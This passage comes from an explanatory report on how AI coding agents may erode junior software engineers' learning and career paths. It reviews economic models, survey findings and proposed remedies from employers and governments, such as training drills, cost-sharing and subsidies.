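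Juniors who do find jobs may learn less from them. *‘Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology’* (Woollacott, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 developers in which three in ten said AI was already harming their career progression. Respondents mentioned problems including a lack of hands-on learning. In Anthropic's staff study, one employee said junior colleagues now asked them questions less often.

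### Whether the problem corrects itself

If senior engineers become scarce, their pay should rise and attract more people to the career. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows why this may not be enough, even if everyone can borrow freely and no firm ignores its effects on others. When automating junior tasks saves only a little money, it lowers junior pay by about as much as it raises senior pay. Suppose a junior earns $10,000 less this year and will earn $10,000 more ten years from now. At 5% interest, the later gain is worth only about $6,100 today. This makes the career less attractive, so fewer people start it, and in the long run the economy produces less.

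When automation saves a lot, the direct gain outweighs this loss. Asriyan and colleagues find support for their mechanism in US data on robots. Industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks lost more jobs, had older workers on average, and had pay that rose more steeply with age, but they estimate that robots still raised total output. Coding agents may be closer to the case where the gain outweighs the loss, because they seem to have saved a lot of work in the Bun and Copilot rewrites.

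AI could also make training cheaper. A junior can ask it for help at any hour and study far more examples than a senior colleague would have time to explain. If this cut the cost of training in the example from 60 to 30, the firm would spend 30 to gain 50 and would train people again, even with no routine work for them to do. The experiments on learning suggest the saving depends on how juniors use AI, because those who simply accepted its code learned less.

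Better AI might also make the lost skills unnecessary, as compilers did with assembly. A shortage of people who can judge code would then do little harm. But nobody knows whether this will happen before today's juniors would have become seniors. Training engineers who aren't needed would waste some money, while training too few could create a shortage that takes more than a decade to make up. An individual firm has little reason to care about this difference, because it can hope to hire engineers trained by other firms.

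### What employers and governments can do

Employers can start by changing how their juniors use AI. The change with the best evidence is requiring juniors to explain the code AI writes, as in Sankaranarayanan's experiment. Employers can also have juniors work with seniors, as Harwood does at Manchester, though nobody has measured how well his approach works. He told Stokel-Walker that part of the job is now teaching juniors "how to police the tool", which means reviewing its output and understanding why some of its choices might cause problems.

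Practice without AI is easier to justify to a firm than general training, because the firm benefits even if some engineers later leave. In a drill that could take an afternoon, the team turns off its AI agents, someone plants a fault in a copy of the system, and the others try to find and repair it. Repeating the drill every few months with new faults of similar difficulty would show whether the team was getting slower. No published trial seems to have tested such drills on programmers.

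Paid training time costs more, so employers need a way to recover the money. Kellogg Insight suggests that trainees could agree to work for lower pay for an extended period afterwards. If this reduced the share who leave from 50% to 20%, the firm in the example would get back at least 80 for the 60 it spent. But the trainees would earn less and find it harder to leave a bad employer. Garicano also suggests that competing firms could share the cost of training. Poaching would then matter less, because an engineer's next employer would probably have helped pay for the training.

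Governments can share the cost too. Garicano cites Singapore's SkillsFuture programme, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. He gives no results for it, and some of the money may pay for training that firms would have provided anyway. Afrouzi and colleagues recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising the creation of new ones. They warn that a general tax on AI could backfire by discouraging both. The narrower tax might be hard to apply to programming, where the same agent may automate existing tasks and create new ones in one afternoon.

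In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the best policy deliberately makes AI less accurate. A summary by the MIT Stone Center describes a temporary moratorium on agentic AI followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* considers this politically infeasible. For programming, less accurate agents would also mean more faults for people to catch. Paying engineers to write up and publish what they learn would help maintain shared knowledge without adding faults, and a single firm could start without waiting for a law.
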